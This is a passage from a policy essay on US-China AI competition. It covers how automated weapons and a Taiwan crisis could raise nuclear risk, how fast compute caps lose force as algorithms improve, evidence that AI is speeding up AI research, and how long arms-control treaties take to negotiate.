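Automated warfare can also make the race for decisive advantage more dangerous. A government that bombs a data centre to stop a rival's AI programme needs the fighting to end there. If the victim's air defences, drones and cyber forces respond automatically, the fighting may continue, and Brundage doubts that existing hotlines are fast enough to help. Secret cyberattacks could also lead both sides to enter the confrontation expecting to win, because one might not know that the other had already compromised its systems.

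Taiwan could bring the two dangers together. It makes a large share of the chips that both countries need for the race, and their navies are most likely to meet in the waters around it. The specialists who answered the Taiwan questions thought that an invasion by 2030 would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. They put the chance of an invasion at 25 per cent, which implies that more than half of the risk they saw lay in futures where China invades (0.25 × 2.3 = 0.58). For superforecasters the share is about 36 per cent. These figures are rough because medians from different people don't combine exactly, and an invasion might not cause every catastrophe that follows it. A war over Taiwan could begin for reasons unrelated to AI and then give each side a motive to destroy the other's data centres, while automated weapons fought at close range.

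Smaller wars can increase both dangers too. There were 61 armed conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues argue that such wars let armies test AI weapons, which shows rivals what the weapons can do and speeds up the competition. The wars may also lead governments to field systems before they are safe.

These links change how much each limit reduces the risk of nuclear war. Suppose racing doubles the chance that automation leads to nuclear use in a crisis, from 1 to 2 per cent, and automation doubles the chance that a preventive attack escalates to nuclear use, from 20 to 40 per cent.

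| Situation | Nuclear use through escalation | Nuclear use through the race | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with automated forces | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| No race, but automated forces | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Racing, with automation made safe | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Ending the race would remove 1.1 percentage points of risk, and making automation safe would remove 1.3. These add up to 2.4, more than the original total of 1.6, because the risk that requires both causes is counted under each measure. Kempkey and colleagues warn about this kind of double counting. Without the links, a perfect compute limit would have removed only 0.3 points, and its supporters could defend it as a way to prevent nuclear war only by pointing to a fairly small risk. With the links, it removes more than three times as much, and most of the gain comes from crises in which nobody was thinking about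 superintelligence.

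## When each kind of limit has to be in place

The calculation above assumes that each remedy takes effect on the first day and protects for ten full years. In practice, a compute limit or a lab limit has to take effect before one country has, or believes it has, a lead it will not trade away. A use restriction has to take effect before the next serious crisis, and governments can keep tightening it after their forces field the weapons.

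### A lead that nobody will trade away

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to each of two countries and losing it is worth nothing. Racing also exposes each of them to shared dangers, such as losing control of the AI, which cost 20. A treaty that keeps the two level is worth 50 to each. If *w* is a country's own estimate of its chance of winning, it signs when

50 > 100 × *w* − 20

With these invented numbers, a country signs as long as it puts its chance of winning the race below 70 per cent. Evenly matched rivals would both sign, but a country that put its chance at 80 per cent would refuse. Its rival could offer it more than half of the benefits, but could not credibly promise to keep sharing them once the leader had given up its lead. If both governments put the harm from the shared dangers at 40, the threshold would rise to 90 per cent, so good evidence that AI can escape control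 would give negotiators more time.

Some other changes would close the window for good. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI sorts changes by how easily governments could undo them. A government that refuses inspectors can later admit them. Collecting chips after thousands of owners have bought them would be difficult, and nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient training method.

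Training a dangerous model would also be almost impossible to reverse. A cluster of only a few chips could run it. The best openly available models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A state that deleted such a model could not prove to its rivals that no copy was left. A lab limit therefore has to prevent the training rather than require the model's deletion afterwards. Barnett applies this even to models that could do no direct harm but could automate AI research.

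Nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore concludes that governments should act early. The same advice would apply to almost any worrying technology, so how persuasive it is here depends on evidence that the deadline is near.

Michael Mazarr doubts that there is a single deadline. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and many of its advantages to take years to become products or weapons. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, a country that is behind has more time to negotiate. But he accepts that leaders who expect a sudden shift might act on that belief, and one alarmed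 government would be enough to end the talks.

### Changing the rules for weapons already in service

If the yearly chance of a crisis is 5 per cent, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent within two years and 40 per cent within ten. The harm from delaying a use restriction therefore grows roughly in proportion to the delay. A restriction that arrives five years late still covers the second half of the decade, but a compute cap may have no effect if it arrives after the decisive model has been built.

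Armed forces can also change their rules quickly, as the US Air Force did with Patriot in the middle of the 2003 war, although the crews' habits took much longer to change.

Changes cost more later because armed forces reorganise around their machines. A headquarters where 20 people spend all their time approving targets at 20 seconds each would need 600 people to approve the same number at ten minutes each. The army may have posted those people elsewhere or never recruited them. A navy that built its boats without a reliable link to an operator would have to refit them before it could require an operator's approval. These are good reasons to agree on rules before a system enters service, but a government that misses that moment can still pay to make the changes later.

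### How a compute cap ages

A cap loses strength after governments sign it, because better methods get the same ability out of less computing. Suppose governments set the cap at 1/*M* of the computing needed to train a dangerous model, and this requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year. The cap keeps the dangerous model out of reach for

log *M* / log *r* years

A cap set at one hundredth of the dangerous level lasts about 4.2 years if *r* is 3, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

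Newer estimates mostly show a faster fall, but they vary widely. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* averages across several levels of ability to get its figure of 60, though its author expects closer to 20 for the coming year. At the slow end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6 when the training data and model size stay the same.

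| Yearly fall in computing needed | Where the figure comes from | Cap at 1/100 of the dangerous level lasts | Cap at 1/10,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 9.8 years | 19.6 years |
| 2 times | Epoch AI, low end | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 3 times | Cited by Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 50 times | Epoch AI, high end | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

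The tenfold figure is probably the safest of these to plan with, though there is little evidence for it. Gundlach's figure leaves out improvements in training data, which may account for most of the recent gains and would weaken a cap just as better algorithms would.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, making the cap a hundred times lower adds only two years. Slowing that fall to threefold a year would add slightly more, which is the best argument for the MIRI draft's unpopular ban on research into more efficient training.

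A cap on training compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who could not do larger runs would miss the larger gains. But the paper extrapolates from experiments at or below 10¹⁸ operations to runs 100,000 times larger, and Epoch AI points out that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

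People could also get round the cap by using existing models to train smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities and took 3 per cent as much computing to train. Under the MIRI draft, the strongest models trained before the treaty would stay in use, so they could be used to train smaller models.

The two governments could make the cap fall automatically each year unless both agreed to keep it unchanged. If lowering it required both to agree, any dispute would leave an outdated cap in force. But a cap that started at the draft's 10²⁴ operations and fell tenfold a year would reach 10²² after two years. Sixteen H100s, few enough to escape the draft's register, can perform that many operations in a week. At some point inspectors would no longer be able to find the clusters able to exceed the cap.

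### How near the deadline may be

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

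The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a speed-up of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

Other evidence, however, points the same way. According to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development by August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic chose and applied that measure itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

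A doubled pace would also shorten the life of a cap. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that progress comes from more computing as well as better methods. If better methods alone have doubled the overall pace, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Applied to the threefold rate, this speedup would cut the life of the hundredfold cap from 4.2 years to between 1.4 and 1.7. The cap would prevent some, but not all, of this acceleration by restricting large experiments.

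Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry for a company, and it shows why governments may miss the deadline. The facts a rival could use to judge how much time is left would also help it catch up. If an invited evaluator cannot publish them, Beijing will have to rely on spies and guesswork.

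Forecasters who read the same evidence disagree by more than a decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said on 13 November that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI quickly learned to solve well-defined mathematical problems, and he thinks much of AI research consists of similar problems.

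In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the estimate was an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

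Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself quickly on a fixed stock of chips. The answer affects both how soon a compute cap would be needed and how well it would work. If progress needs ever more computing, as Erdil thinks more likely, a cap would slow everyone down, but the deadline is probably years away. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model such a world, where spending on computing also drives the discovery of better methods. If Kokotajlo is right, the deadline is close, and a cap that came after AI had learned to do the research would not stop it from improving itself on existing chips.

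The automation of research is only a proxy for the real deadline. A rival might panic before then, or, if Mazarr is right, a country with automated researchers might still need years to turn their work into military power. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so there would be some warning of a hardware buildup, but there might be none of a leap in software.

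### How long inspectors take to arrive

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | Inspections began | Inspections if talks opened in January 2027 and took as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | October 1971 | May 1972 | None | None (signed by August 2027) |
| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | May 2009 | April 2010 | April 2011 | Late 2028 |
| INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles | November 1981 | December 1987 | July 1988 | Mid-2033 |
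| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | June 1982 | July 1991 | March 1995 | Autumn 2039 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | June 1997 | About 2044 |

A compute treaty that took as long as START I would be in place just in time if Erdil's median date is right. It would have to be completed as quickly as New START if Patel's forecast is right. New START was fast because its negotiators inherited definitions, data formats and experienced inspectors from START I, whereas a compute treaty has no predecessor to draw on.

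Politics caused some of the delay. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in November 1983 and returned in March 1985, and the two sides concluded the treaty less than three years later. Leaders frightened by AI might move as quickly, but they may not be frightened until the deadline is very close.

The cap's margin also shrinks during negotiations. At the tenfold annual rate, a cap set a hundred times below the dangerous level when talks began would have no margin left after two years. If talks took about six years, as those on the INF Treaty did, the computing needed for a dangerous model would have fallen about a million times. Negotiators would do better to agree on a method for setting the cap first and choose the number at the end.

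### Which to negotiate first

The case for starting with use restrictions is that governments can agree on them now. The United States and China already have a channel for AI incidents and are working on a military memorandum. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, as a basis for further measures. Use restrictions could also keep the harder talks possible by helping to prevent a war between the two countries, which Barnett notes would end even basic diplomacy about AI.

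Supporters of race limits can reply that governments may be unable to make up a year spent on something else. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years, and a race treaty takes seven years to negotiate from scratch. Starting today gives a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time. Spending a year on use restrictions first lowers that to 20 per cent if the later talks still take seven years, but raises it to 50 per cent if the experience cuts them to four. On these invented numbers, starting with use restrictions makes sense only if it shortens the later talks by more than the year it takes.

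Starting with battlefield rules might not save any time in reaching limits on the race for decisive advantage. Officers who draft rules for ships learn little about counting chips, and easy agreements can use up the political attention that harder ones need. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, they greatly reduced the fallout that had alarmed the public but carried on testing underground. Countries did not sign a complete ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. The same could happen with AI. Voters who hear that two presidents have opened a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" may assume that somebody is dealing with superintelligence, even if the meetings cover only hacking and drones.

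The usual reply is that channels opened for one purpose can serve another. New START supports this, but that treaty reused arrangements made for the same weapons. The incident channel would help with race limits only if it came to cover more than incidents. Barnett suggests that the two powers tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. A government that received such reports for several years would know much more about what it was being asked to inspect.

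Negotiating both kinds of limit at once looks better than negotiating either one first. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May and their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles the next day. Naval officers had led the work on the naval agreement and arms control negotiators had led the work on missiles, so the easier agreement took little time from the people working on the harder missile limits. Presidents were still needed for both agreements, and today's presidents have not shown that they want the harder kind of limit.

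Some of the preparation doesn't need a treaty. Barnett proposes building location trackers into new AI chips, steering small customers towards cloud services instead of selling them chips, and developing monitors that can tell training from ordinary use. An American government that rejects any cap might still want the trackers and the shift to cloud services to keep chips away from China. Persuading such a government to support monitors would be harder, because their main use is to reassure a rival, yet monitors are what a hurried treaty would be most likely to lack. If governments miss the deadline, they will have to fall back on measures such as Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, which also need years of construction before they protect anyone.
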